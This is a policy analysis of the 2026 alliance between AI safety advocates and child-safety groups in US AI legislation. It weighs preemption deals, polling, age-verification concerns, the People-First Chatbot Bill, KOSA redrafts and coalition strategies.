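The Senate's September draft instead offered a trade to AI safety advocates. The federal government would have gained the power to stop an unsafe model, which SB 53 does not give California. In exchange, Congress would have overridden state AI laws, perhaps including laws on children's chatbots. An AI safety group could reasonably think that preventing a catastrophe mattered more than keeping those laws, and accept the draft even if its child-safety partners objected.

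The alliance publicly opposed such a trade, since ARI's joint letter to the Senate that month asked for federal standards that states could exceed. But senators had not yet shown its members a finished text, and a group can more easily defend its partners' laws in a letter than reject a federal power it has wanted for years.

In the autumn of 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, urged AI safety advocates to negotiate with the people who want fewer rules on AI (Leicht, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*), and the journalist Shakeel Hashim answered that they should hold out (Transformer, *A deal not worth making*).

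Leicht predicted that as AI entered people's lives, voters would care more about jobs and children, and he saw no reason for their concern about catastrophic risk to grow as fast. AI safety advocates would then become a minor part of a coalition with other priorities. Child-safety groups and trade unions would join them to block a moratorium, because it threatened laws that each group favoured, but would have little reason to fight for a rule on frontier models.

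Leicht did not think adding such a rule to a popular children's bill would solve the problem. Legislators cut clauses from bills to win the last few votes, and they would cut the one with the weakest support. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee, had announced $100 million in funding and could campaign against that clause alone, without opposing child protection. Partners might even stop inviting AI safety advocates to meetings if the advocates attracted hostile lobbyists.

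He therefore wanted a deal before the midterms. Congress would pass strong but narrow rules on frontier models, including at least light testing before release or rules that apply to whole companies, and would preempt state laws over a somewhat wider area than those rules covered. AI safety advocates would have to leave their partners' demands out of the bill, though Congress could deal with child safety separately. He suggested negotiating in private at first, because advocates who openly discussed a deal that later failed would damage their standing with their partners. Groups with close ties to the coalition could express "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill.

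Hashim thought Leicht had overestimated the opposition. He saw only weak evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee and the model for Leading the Future, had changed election results. He also doubted that a broad deal could pass. Supporters of preemption had failed to find 50 votes for the moratorium and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would ask for exemptions beyond child safety, and each one would lose Republican votes.

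Hashim also argued that abandoning the coalition would confirm the accusation that AI safety advocates were scheming and close to industry, and would make future partners wary of them. He accepted Leicht's prediction that other issues would drown out frontier safety, but drew the opposite conclusion, that people with little public support of their own need allies more. He proposed trading preemption for federal transparency rules, formal authority for CAISI and perhaps a testing regime, with preemption limited to those subjects.

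Events in 2026 have partly supported both men. The White House framework addressed child safety but left out catastrophic risk, which fits Leicht's warning. But the Senate draft went well beyond the light testing he had treated as a minimum, and senators were negotiating it almost a year after he said the advocates' position would weaken. Some groups on the child-safety side also signed the September letter on catastrophic risk and others stayed out, whereas Leicht's argument gave reason to expect them to stay out.

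The FRONTIER Act is close to the narrow trade that Hashim recommended. It has sponsors in both parties but has not passed. Many members of the coalition opposed Trahan's talks before she published a text. A narrow deal may still anger partners if they learn about it late.

Hashim's case against the broad deal is stronger than Leicht's case for it. Leicht's plan asked AI safety advocates to give up their partners' laws for a federal bill that might never pass, and the private assurances he recommended would have been very damaging if they had leaked. The advocates held out and have not won a federal law, but Congress has not overridden SB 53 either. The case for refusing would be weaker if senators published a bill that had 60 votes, included a real power to block dangerous models, and exempted state laws on children from preemption. AI safety advocates could then accept it without sacrificing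 the child-safety groups, though the digital-rights groups would be the partners most likely to be left with nothing.

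## Is the alliance worth its costs to AI safety?

An AI safety group that protects its partners' laws by turning down a federal deal must believe the partnership is worth more than the deal. So far that belief looks reasonable. The alliance helped save state laws on frontier models, and most of the damage its critics expect has not happened. But it has left AI safety advocates with less freedom to negotiate and given opponents a way to attack their motives. There is also only a little evidence so far for its largest promised benefit, that laws on chatbots will lead to laws on catastrophic risk.

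### What the polls show

Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* points out that the first deaths the public blamed on language models were teenagers' suicides, not the biological or cyber attacks that AI safety researchers had warned about. It adds that few things provoke an outcry as quickly as harm to children. AI safety advocates who join a child-safety campaign therefore take up a cause that voters already understand.

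Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reported in November 2025 that 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, and that 78% of British people wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them. The article paraphrases both poll questions and doesn't name either poll's sponsor. The American figure may come from the Institute for Family Studies, whose poll found almost the same result.

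Questions like these make support look stronger than it is. Few people will tell a pollster that an industry's growth matters more than children, and their answers don't show whether they would upload a passport to use a chatbot or change their vote over the issue. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in October 2026 set a harder test by letting voters name any issue they liked. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important one in deciding their vote, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

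*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote when NBC's exit poll asked about them directly. The two results are compatible, since people can care about an issue a pollster raises without ranking it first. More voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Neither poll separated views on chatbots or catastrophes from views on data centres, which many voters dislike for reasons such as their electricity bills.

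The alliance can still help AI safety advocates as long as voters care more about children than about extinction. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranked lowest among people's concerns, which suggests they do. Advocates might also find support without mentioning children. In a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, only 32% of Americans felt confident about AI and 17% wanted more use of it in everyday life, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

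### From chatbots to catastrophic risk

The most ambitious case for the alliance is the carry-over argument, which holds that systems built to protect children could later be used for other AI risks. Suppose a state requires an outside audit of every chatbot before children can use it. Companies have to give auditors access to unreleased models, the state has to hire people who can judge the results, and courts start to decide what careful testing involves. If legislators later worry about biological weapons, they can add them to the list of risks auditors check instead of building a new system.

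Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media made a version of this argument to Transformer. He compared an AI product to a child's car seat, which has to be tested, and thought similar testing of AI would benefit more than just children. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's online lives at the London School of Economics, said adults were just as vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery, so they would benefit from safer design too.

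California's experience is discouraging. The original version of AB 1064 would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. Governor Newsom vetoed a later version that Weiss called "watered-down", and the law he signed instead, SB 243, creates no system of audits. Zvi reports in *AI #138 Part 2* that child-safety advocates disagreed about whether SB 243 was too timid to be worth supporting. So California dropped the audit requirement, the part of the children's bill that would have been most useful against catastrophic risk. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, passed that autumn without help from a children's bill.

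Lawsuits provide better evidence. State attorneys general sued OpenAI mainly over harm to children, but their complaints also cover "rogue" AI agents, which concern AI safety advocates. No court has ruled on those claims. But if a court held that a company must test a chatbot properly before releasing it to teenagers, lawyers would soon cite the ruling in cases about other dangers.

Even if the argument succeeds, auditors who can tell whether a chatbot manipulates a lonely 14-year-old may not be able to tell whether it would help someone grow a dangerous virus. The state would keep its legal power to demand access, but it would need different experts.

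Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that ideally Congress would require transparency and audits from frontier companies and address risks to children within that framework. He worried that separate laws for separate risks would leave gaps. Utah's HB 286, a state bill close to his design, failed.

### Narrow rules

Public anger over children's deaths may lead to weak laws. Soon after the Raine family sued OpenAI, Leicht wrote in *AI & Child Safety* that this anger was a rare chance to regulate persuasive AI systems' treatment of all users. He feared legislators would waste it on age limits and special modes for children.

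He expected such rules to fail because children lie about their age, open new accounts and wear their parents down. Others would move to worse products. In Louisiana, for example, he said restrictions on pornography had sent visitors from mainstream sites to less responsible ones. A company that had complied with the law could then blame the next death on the child who got round the check, or on a parent who allowed it, while the public would think politicians had dealt with the problem.

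Some of this has happened. Most Australian under-16s still use social media despite the age limit. OpenAI responded to the Raine case with parental controls and age prediction, and later welcomed the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parents.

The shift of blame remains a prediction, since no company has yet used compliance with a chatbot law as its excuse in a major case. Leicht's fear about lost momentum looks too pessimistic so far, given the Senate's September draft on catastrophic risk. Weiss answers this kind of worry by saying that concern for children brought safety into AI debates that had been mostly about beating China. There seem to be no public figures on how much staff time AI safety groups spend on children's bills, so it is hard to say how much other work they have given up.

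### Harmful policies

Some AI safety advocates have argued in online debates that most campaigning for children's safety does a great deal of harm, and that its usefulness to AI safety is a lucky exception. On this view, an AI safety group that gives child-safety groups money, contacts or credibility shares responsibility for what those groups do next.

Others reply that child-safety campaigners are among the few people who have persuaded AI companies to restrict what their models can do and to enforce the restrictions. They say that pressure from these campaigners is why companies have tended to put stricter filters on image generators than on text models. They also link harm to children with risks from AI in general, because a company that trains a model to hold people's attention may end up with one that flatters and manipulates them.

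The objection is strongest where an AI safety group has publicly supported a bill, as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did with the CHATBOT Act. The bill has not become law, but if Congress passes it and a parent uses a child's chat records against the child, the two groups will bear some of the responsibility.

Age checks have already caused some harms, such as the theft of ID photos that users had sent to Discord. But no AI safety group appears to have campaigned for those checks. The alliance may have strengthened people who did, though nobody has shown that it caused any age-check law to pass.

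### The charge of using children as a pretext

In Utah, opponents accused AI safety groups of hiding behind children. *The AI Safety Racket*, published in March 2026 by Dossier, a partisan newsletter that sided with the White House, described the campaign for HB 286 as a left-wing operation "with a Republican mask".

Dossier alleged that Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign five days before he introduced the bill. It said the Secure AI Project, another backer, hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby and commissioned a poll that put Republican support at 91%. It traced the money behind the campaign to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and above all to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

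The funding claims are unverified allegations from a hostile source. Campaign-finance reports could settle the claim about the $10,000, and tax filings might settle some of the others. Dossier's link between Encode and Moskovitz's network looks weak because it runs through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and much of FLI's wealth appears to come from Vitalik Buterin. If Encode did make the donation, it may simply have been supporting a legislator who already agreed with it.

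Dossier was right that much of HB 286 had nothing to do with children, but anyone who read the bill could see that, and its child-safety duties were real. Critics had better grounds to complain about ARI's "Kids AI Safety Bill" headline.

The attack is an observed downside of the alliance, but there is little sign that it did much damage. The White House had condemned HB 286 about a month before the article appeared, and its memo did not mention funding. In June, Fiefia won his state Senate race (presumably the Republican primary), according to an Axios story that Encode AI reproduced.

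Half a year before the Utah attack, Leicht predicted something worse in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that once opponents could trace some public support to AI safety donors, officials would dismiss all of it, including support that had arisen spontaneously. He said senior officials were already watching where the money went. It would be hard to show that donor money has led officials to dismiss public support, because the White House had its own reasons to oppose state AI laws.

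Secrecy about donors makes the charge harder to answer. Transformer calculated that Public First Action, the non-profit that ARI's president helps to lead, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections and normally have to name their donors. The money could not have come from Anthropic's $20 million gift, because its terms ruled out spending on federal elections. By November Anthropic had given the non-profit $40 million, according to Gage.

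Gage also describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI ally of the industry's Leading the Future. That may be a mistake, since social conservatives founded the group to seek tougher AI rules.

Child-safety groups also care where a campaign's money comes from. Some left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. But the same article reports that Common Sense Media asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children's AI safety. An AI safety group with hidden industry donors could lose some of its partners if the donors' names came out.

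Defenders of AI safety have mostly answered a broader accusation, that the whole cause is a front. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting this accusation for their own reasons, though he agreed that well-funded groups warning about AI also deserve scepticism. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputed the claim that warnings about AI serve the companies that make it. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

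That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not address the narrower complaint that people who mainly fear extinction are asking for votes in the name of children. An AI safety group can answer that complaint only by being open about its donors and everything a bill would do.

### Systems for identifying people

EFF fears that age checks could tie private conversations to real names. Thieves could steal those records or careless companies could leak them, and a future government could order a chatbot company to name everyone who had asked about abortion or a planned protest.

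Leicht shares part of this worry. In *AI & Child Safety* he wrote that age rules strict enough to work would intrude heavily on privacy, and that enforcement in Britain had led the authorities to oppose VPNs. Some AI safety advocates have another reason to worry, because they fear AI will help a small group seize power. Such a group could control people more easily if private conversations were linked to people's names.

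Age checks have already spread. Texas extended them from pornography sites to app stores within about two years. Political misuse of age-check records from chatbots is still only a prediction. The alliance has so far added little to either danger, since no AI safety group is known to have endorsed the GUARD Act.

The pressure to endorse age checks will continue, though. Weiss told Transformer that Common Sense Media strongly supports age assurance and called it "the linchpin" of most rules for children. AI safety advocates may want some identity checks themselves. A company that sells an unrestricted biology model, for example, should probably find out who its customers are. Checking a few hundred laboratories is very different from checking everyone who wants an AI companion, but a group that defends the laboratory checks will need to explain why it rejects the others.

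### Technical and libertarian allies

Many supporters of AI safety come from technical circles, where distrust of government is common. Some may dislike age checks enough to leave the movement, which could lose a lot of money if they are also donors. In *The Flood*, written in mid-2026, Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies went public. He warned that some of them supported AI safety in principle but had qualms about the current coalition, and might give nothing.

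Libertarian hostility to AI safety is easy to find. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. At a public debate in November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier AI. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

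Both critics were attacking ideas that AI safety advocates themselves hold, so dropping the child-safety groups would not win those critics over. No named donor, engineer or libertarian group appears to have broken with AI safety because of the alliance. The alliance could still matter to people who accept the case for rules on frontier AI but dislike surveillance.

One reply is that unpopular allies do little harm to a popular cause. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) gives the example of Senator Bernie Sanders, who opposed Flock's surveillance cameras. Many right-wing users said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. The example is encouraging for anyone who hopes to unite left and right, but it also shows that opposition to surveillance can be popular. And it concerns public opinion, whereas a movement that depends on a few rich donors and skilled engineers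 can suffer badly if even a small number of them leave.

### When allies mean different things by "safety"

Several of these objections come from a general problem with conflationary alliances, in which people unite around a word that each of them understands differently. "AI safety" can easily become such a word. Common Sense Media and FLI could both campaign for safety audits and disagree only when someone had to write the test, because Common Sense Media wanted to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm and FLI whether it could escape human control.

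The larger partner usually has more say at that point. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed laws on AI. Sanders spoke at length about the risk of extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer concluded that traditional AI safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

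AI safety advocates disagree about how much this matters. Some see other people's worries as a way to gain votes for policies that everyone in the coalition wants. Others say the main task is to make people understand that companies are trying to build machines more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control them. They regard talk of present harms as a distraction unless it leads to that point, because they think that only drastic measures such as an international pause would help, and that nobody will support those without understanding the danger.

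Both arguments can be right about different policies. A parent who wants chatbots tested has reason to support audits and whistleblower protections without thinking about superintelligence, but has little reason to support an international pause. Allies can also change their minds. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter on catastrophic risk.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that a popular movement needs fixed demands, while the right demands on AI keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a particular limit on computing power, for example, might now be defending an unworkable rule. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands accordingly, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction from AI is falling. He expected a movement without such a measure to drift over time towards more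 popular causes, such as general hostility to technology companies. He preferred small groups that speak for a particular constituency, and praised Encode for combining youth advocacy with work on child sexual abuse material.

Staying small may not be safer. Quiet work with officials produced President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that such successes proved fragile under Trump. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the idea that the public is a wild force with unpredictable effects. She also thinks regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little, so an imperfect movement would worry her less than it worries Leicht.

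The clearest observed cost is that AI safety groups now have less room to negotiate. When Trahan and Obernolte published their draft in June, ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not mention the draft's rules on frontier safety, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thought most child-safety groups and unions would never accept preemption in exchange for a narrow safety law, so groups that depended on them could not explore such a deal. He conceded that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but asked what a politician who cared about AI safety and disagreed with the coalition on other matters would learn from those advertisements.

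### The strategy dispute of late 2026

In the autumn, AI safety advocates began to argue about something more basic than their choice of allies. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compared two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, ideally for decades. Plan C is a fallback in case the race continues. The companies that take the danger most seriously would stay ahead of the others, then pause together at the last moment and use their lead to make superintelligent AI safe.

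Alexander prefers Plan A but wants to keep Plan C available. He criticized the view that a responsible company must stop at once whatever its rivals do, which he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had chosen a weak version of the idea, and that one company could pause, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody followed.

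Others doubted the companies themselves. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) called for people outside effective altruism to take the lead. Buterin said Plan C amounted in practice to the familiar argument that the good side must build powerful AI first. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he complained that AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area had moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a few people who are sure they are right try to win before anyone else can.

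None of these writers was discussing child safety, but the alliance's value depends on which of their plans one favors. Alexander says that Plan A benefits from mass awareness and from politicians who understand the danger. Child-safety groups can provide an audience and introductions to legislators, though many of their supporters would still need persuading that a pause is necessary. Plan C requires a few companies to be well ahead and willing to use their lead carefully. Bereaved parents can do little to bring that about, and a coalition that treats every AI company as an enemy might slow the ones Alexander wants in front.

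## Can one policy satisfy both constituencies?

Child-safety campaigners, privacy lawyers and an AI safety group have already agreed on a model chatbot bill for state legislatures, and it does not require age checks. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), who work for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill*. More than 70 organisations endorsed it when it came out on 22 January 2026, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026).

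### The People-First bill

The bill treats a chatbot as a product, so a company would answer for injuries much as the maker of a faulty airbag does. It protects users of every age and covers any automated system that simulates conversation, not only companions. These are its main rules:

- Companies could not sell users' chats or use them to target advertisements. They could train models on an adult's chats only with consent, and not at all on a minor's.
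- Government bodies could demand chats from a company only with a wiretap warrant, which is generally harder to get than an ordinary search warrant.
- A chatbot would have to tell users that it was not human before it first replied, every hour after that, and whenever they asked. It could not pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional.
- Companies would have to assess their chatbots for risks of harm every month, reduce those risks and publish information about them.
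- A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care.

The rules for minors apply when a company knows, or should know from objective circumstances, that a user is under age. The CHATBOT Act uses much the same test. One of these rules would require a parent's consent before a company processes a child's chats, and a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it. Each legislature could choose whether the rule covers children under 13 or everyone under 18. If a state chose 18, a 16-year-old who had mentioned her age would need a parent's consent even to ask about algebra.

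Winters and colleagues rewrote the safety section in June. The January text required companies to reduce risks to all users. The June text names the risks: death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use. It requires companies to switch off features that create an unreasonable risk of these harms, but only for users they know, or should know, are minors. Companies would find the new duty easier to understand, but they would also have more reason to find out users' ages.

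The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), the bereaved parents' group ParentsSOS, and unions of nurses and farmers endorsed the model. The Alliance for Secure AI was the only prominent AI safety group to do so. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute and the CAIS Action Fund were not on the list of endorsers.

EFF, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Fight for the Future and Demand Progress were not on it either, though none appears to have opposed the model. EFF would probably welcome the limits on advertising, training and government access, since it wants privacy rules that protect everyone. It would probably object to parental consent and the "should know" test, which it has criticised in other bills.

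Legislators introduced the model bill in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). No state appears to have enacted it. A Vermont chatbot bill, probably this one, died in committee, according to LegiScan's *VT H0784* (2026).

Maryland's version drew heavy opposition at a House hearing in March. CFA, EPIC, Fairplay and the Alliance for Secure AI supported it, while technology trade associations, retailers, insurers and film studios opposed it, according to Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026). The opposition was probably this broad because a definition that covers every conversational system will include many customer-service chatbots. Fairplay told Maryland legislators that opponents had singled out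 the ban on targeted advertising. The state Senate's version had a hearing on 12 March, and as of late May the records show no further action (Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026)).

The model was also competing for attention. Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states that year.

On 9 July Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced a federal version, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which had not endorsed the January model, supported it. The bill would keep state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well as it does. Fairplay said it would also protect lawsuits already under way (*People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, 2026).

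Foushee also sponsors the GUARD Act in the House. *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026), from Foushee's office, says the new bill "builds on" the GUARD Act. Some supporters therefore want the People-First rules in addition to age verification, while a digital-rights group might back the rules in the hope of avoiding age verification.

### Four alternatives to identifying everyone

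The People-First bill combines several ways to protect minors without requiring every user to prove their age. The table compares these measures with parental controls, the main approach of the CHATBOT Act.

| Approach | Whom it protects | Pressure to check ages | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults for every user | Adults, and minors who hide their age | Low, unless the company wants a riskier version for adults | EPIC and Fairplay; EFF and CDT for privacy rules |
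| Duties towards known minors | Minors the company recognises | Low if only actual knowledge counts; higher under a "should know" test | EPIC, Fairplay and Common Sense Media; EFF and the ACLU object to "should know" |
| Product liability | Users of any age, mostly by compensating them and by deterring careless companies | Moderate, because companies may try to exclude minors | EPIC, Fairplay, NCOSE and the Alliance for Secure AI; trade associations object |
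| Parental controls | Children whose parents use the controls | Moderate, because the company has to recognise children and their parents | Encode, ARI and NCOSE; EFF objects |

Safer defaults put the least pressure on companies to identify people. Suppose a chatbot messages users who have been away for a day to draw them back. A ban on such messages would protect lonely adults as well as a 14-year-old who claims to be 30, and the company would not need to know anyone's age.

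The difficulty is deciding who may change the default. If any user can turn the messages back on, the 14-year-old can too. If only adults can, the company has to check users' ages. If nobody can, some adults lose a feature they want. Few would miss messages like these, but many would object to losing romantic role play, and a court would scrutinize a rule more closely if it limited what a chatbot may say to an adult. Universal rules therefore work better for privacy and attention-seeking features than for sexual content.

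Duties that apply only to users known to be minors don't affect adults. If only actual knowledge counts, as in California's SB 243, a company can limit its duties by not asking about age. Under a "should know" test, a company that doesn't ask can still be liable.

Under the federal People-First bill, a minor injured because a company left a risky feature on could claim at least $50,000 on top of her actual losses, or at least $250,000 if the result was a death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and the company should have recognised 20,000 of them as minors. If 100 of those minors won lawsuits, the company would owe at least $5 million, while checking every user's age at $1 each would cost $1 million.

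On these invented figures, checking everyone would be cheaper than paying damages. Turning the feature off for everyone would be cheaper still, unless adults' use of it earned the company more than the checks cost. A "should know" test is therefore most likely to lead to age checks where a risky feature makes money from adults. A clause stating that the law does not require age checks would not change the calculation.

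Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) by Senators Curtis and Schiff, may let companies learn a user's age without collecting documents themselves. It defines an "age signal", perhaps like the one California's AB 1043 will require from operating systems. The Senate bill also requires independent audits, which AI safety advocates want for other reasons.

Product liability covers injuries to users of any age, but a company may still try to identify children and keep them out because it expects more lawsuits and larger awards when a child is hurt. Character.AI and OpenAI both began sorting users by age after bereaved families sued them, before Congress had required it. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, but the timing suggests that liability alone can lead to some form of age assurance.

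Liability also takes effect late, because a family can sue only after an injury. The family then has to show that the chatbot caused the injury, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case. In an ordinary product case, the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective as well. The liability clause in the People-First model would remove that requirement. Companies would have a strong reason to be careful, but they could also withdraw useful services, such as answering medical questions, because no amount of care would protect them from liability.

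The liability clause is a poor tool for AI safety advocates who hope it would also deter companies from releasing models that could help someone build a weapon. It covers injuries to "a user", and the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot would usually be other people. Those victims might still benefit from the bill's separate statement that chatbots are products, but they would have to prove their case under existing law.

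Parental controls depend on a parent knowing that the child uses a chatbot. A teenager who opened a separate account and avoided mentioning his age would still get the rewards and notifications that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) says can keep children hooked.

Digital-rights groups have not rejected all parental tools. In its *Letter For the Record for House Energy & Commerce Committee Markup* (2024), which CDT, Fight for the Future and New America's Open Technology Institute also signed, the ACLU asked that parents be able to protect their children's privacy but not broadly monitor what teenagers see. Legislators could apply the same distinction to chatbots by letting parents set time limits and receive warnings about suicide, but not read a teenager's conversations. That would probably make the CHATBOT Act more acceptable to CDT and the ACLU, though EFF might still object to its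 parental-consent requirement.

### How opponents responded to two redrafts

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) lost some opponents after its sponsors rewrote it. In November 2022, CDT, EFF and Fight for the Future led more than 90 organisations in a letter against the bill. The ACLU and the LGBTQ groups GLAAD and GLSEN also signed, according to Fight for the Future's *More than 90 human rights and LGBTQ groups sign letter opposing KOSA* (2022). Many opponents feared that hostile officials would use the bill's duty of care to make platforms hide material that helped gay and transgender teenagers.

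Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn addressed part of that fear in February 2024. Their new draft tied the duty of care to design features, such as notifications, appearance-altering filters and personalised recommendations. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the duty, though state attorneys general could still enforce other parts of the bill.

Seven national LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD, GLSEN, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project, then wrote to Blumenthal that they would not oppose the new draft if it moved forward. They did not endorse it, but their neutrality still helped the sponsors. KOSA soon had 62 Senate co-sponsors, enough to overcome a filibuster (CT Mirror (2024)).

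More than 20 other LGBTQ groups, many of them in states with hostile legislatures, stayed opposed to the Kids Online Safety Act (The 19th, *Why some LGBTQ groups oppose the current Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024). The main digital-rights groups also stayed opposed, for different reasons.

Fight for the Future (2024) welcomed the smaller role for attorneys general but objected that the duty of care still covered recommendations. A platform that shows a user a friend's post is recommending it, so an official could still object to the post's content. The group wanted the duty to cover only features that work the same way regardless of content, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. It also complained that the sponsors had refused to show it the draft.

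EFF thought that even a duty limited to such features would violate the First Amendment. It argued that nobody would object to an endless scroll of maths problems, so lawmakers must be objecting to the content the scroll delivers. The argument is persuasive for recommendations, which exist to select content, but weaker for notifications, because one that wakes a child at 2 a.m. can do harm whatever its content. EFF acknowledged that other groups had dropped their opposition and said it respected their right to reach their own conclusions (EFF).

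In their June 2024 letter, the ACLU, CDT and their co-signatories said they would prefer that Congress remove the duty of care. Failing that, they asked Congress to exempt recommendation systems from it and to require a higher degree of fault when a design feature recommended content related to mental health. That September the ACLU (2024) opposed both the House bill and a proposed replacement, objecting to the duty of care in each.

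Even the House's 2026 version of KOSA, which has no duty of care, did not win over EFF or the ACLU, because they expected the rest of the package to lead to age checks. Mullin complained on Techdirt that it set different age rules for different services.

The change that satisfied the seven LGBTQ groups has also become less reassuring. It made the FTC the only enforcer of the duty of care, but EFF warned at the time that the president nominates the FTC's members. By August 2026, Fight for the Future feared that President Trump's FTC would use the Senate's children's bills to remove material on abortion, sex education and LGBTQ issues, according to Common Dreams. A safeguard that depends on who enforces a law can fail after an election, so a group that negotiates one should also ask for limits in the law's text.

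EFF also continued to oppose the GUARD Act after its sponsors limited the age checks to AI companions. In a response that Techdirt republished as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain*, EFF objected to the remaining checks, the unclear definition of a companion and the higher fines. It expected the fines to lead small developers to block younger users or remove conversational features.

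The sponsors could meet two of these objections by tightening the definition and reducing the fines for small companies. The objection to age checks is harder to meet. EFF points out that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank, and even anonymous credentials would not help people who have no documents. EFF proposes "targeted enforcement against bad actors" and privacy laws for everyone, but does not say which conduct by a chatbot company should lead to enforcement, so parents who want a specific rule would have little to negotiate over.

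An AI safety group that supports only the bills EFF supports will therefore find few children's bills to endorse. It will have more choice if it follows EPIC or CDT instead. Both back the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, for example, although CDT wants changes.

### Ways to work with both sides

An AI safety group can keep both sets of allies with the least sacrifice by signing joint letters that deal only with preemption. The Alliance for Secure AI did this in June 2026, when it signed the same letter as Fight for the Future and NCOSE. Child-safety partners lose nothing by this, though they may want more help with their own bills. The group still has to read the whole letter, because the signatories of the one Encode signed in December 2025 also celebrated a ruling in favour of age verification.

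A group can also endorse a bill on condition that its sponsors amend it. No AI safety group appears to have done this publicly with an age-check bill, but Fairplay and seven other organisations came close with their October 2025 statement on the GUARD Act. The statement doesn't seem to have damaged Fairplay's relations with the bill's supporters, since NCOSE endorsed the People-First model three months later.

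EPIC was more critical of a rival chatbot bill in Maryland, telling legislators it would be "unworkable" without amendments (EPIC). Sponsors may resent such criticism, or quote a group's praise and ignore its conditions. Hawley partly met one of Fairplay's three requests. An AI safety group that wants more than that should say in advance whether it will withdraw support if sponsors refuse.

Declaring neutrality is a less demanding option for everyone. The seven LGBTQ groups promised not to oppose KOSA but did not endorse it, and EPIC's brief on Texas's pornography law supported neither side. No AI safety group appears to have declared itself neutral on age checks. Encode and ARI do not mention age checks in their published support for the CHATBOT Act, so child-safety and civil-liberties groups have to guess their positions.

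A group could briefly declare that it supports a bill's testing requirements and takes no position on how companies establish a user's age. Common Sense Media, which regards age assurance as essential to most rules for children, might be disappointed, but the group would not be opposing it. EFF would gain little beyond knowing that the group had not endorsed ID checks by signing.

Publicly refusing to support a measure has the greatest downside. But Fight for the Future refused to support the GUARD Act and later signed the June letter alongside NCOSE, so groups that disagree fiercely about age checks can still work together on preemption.

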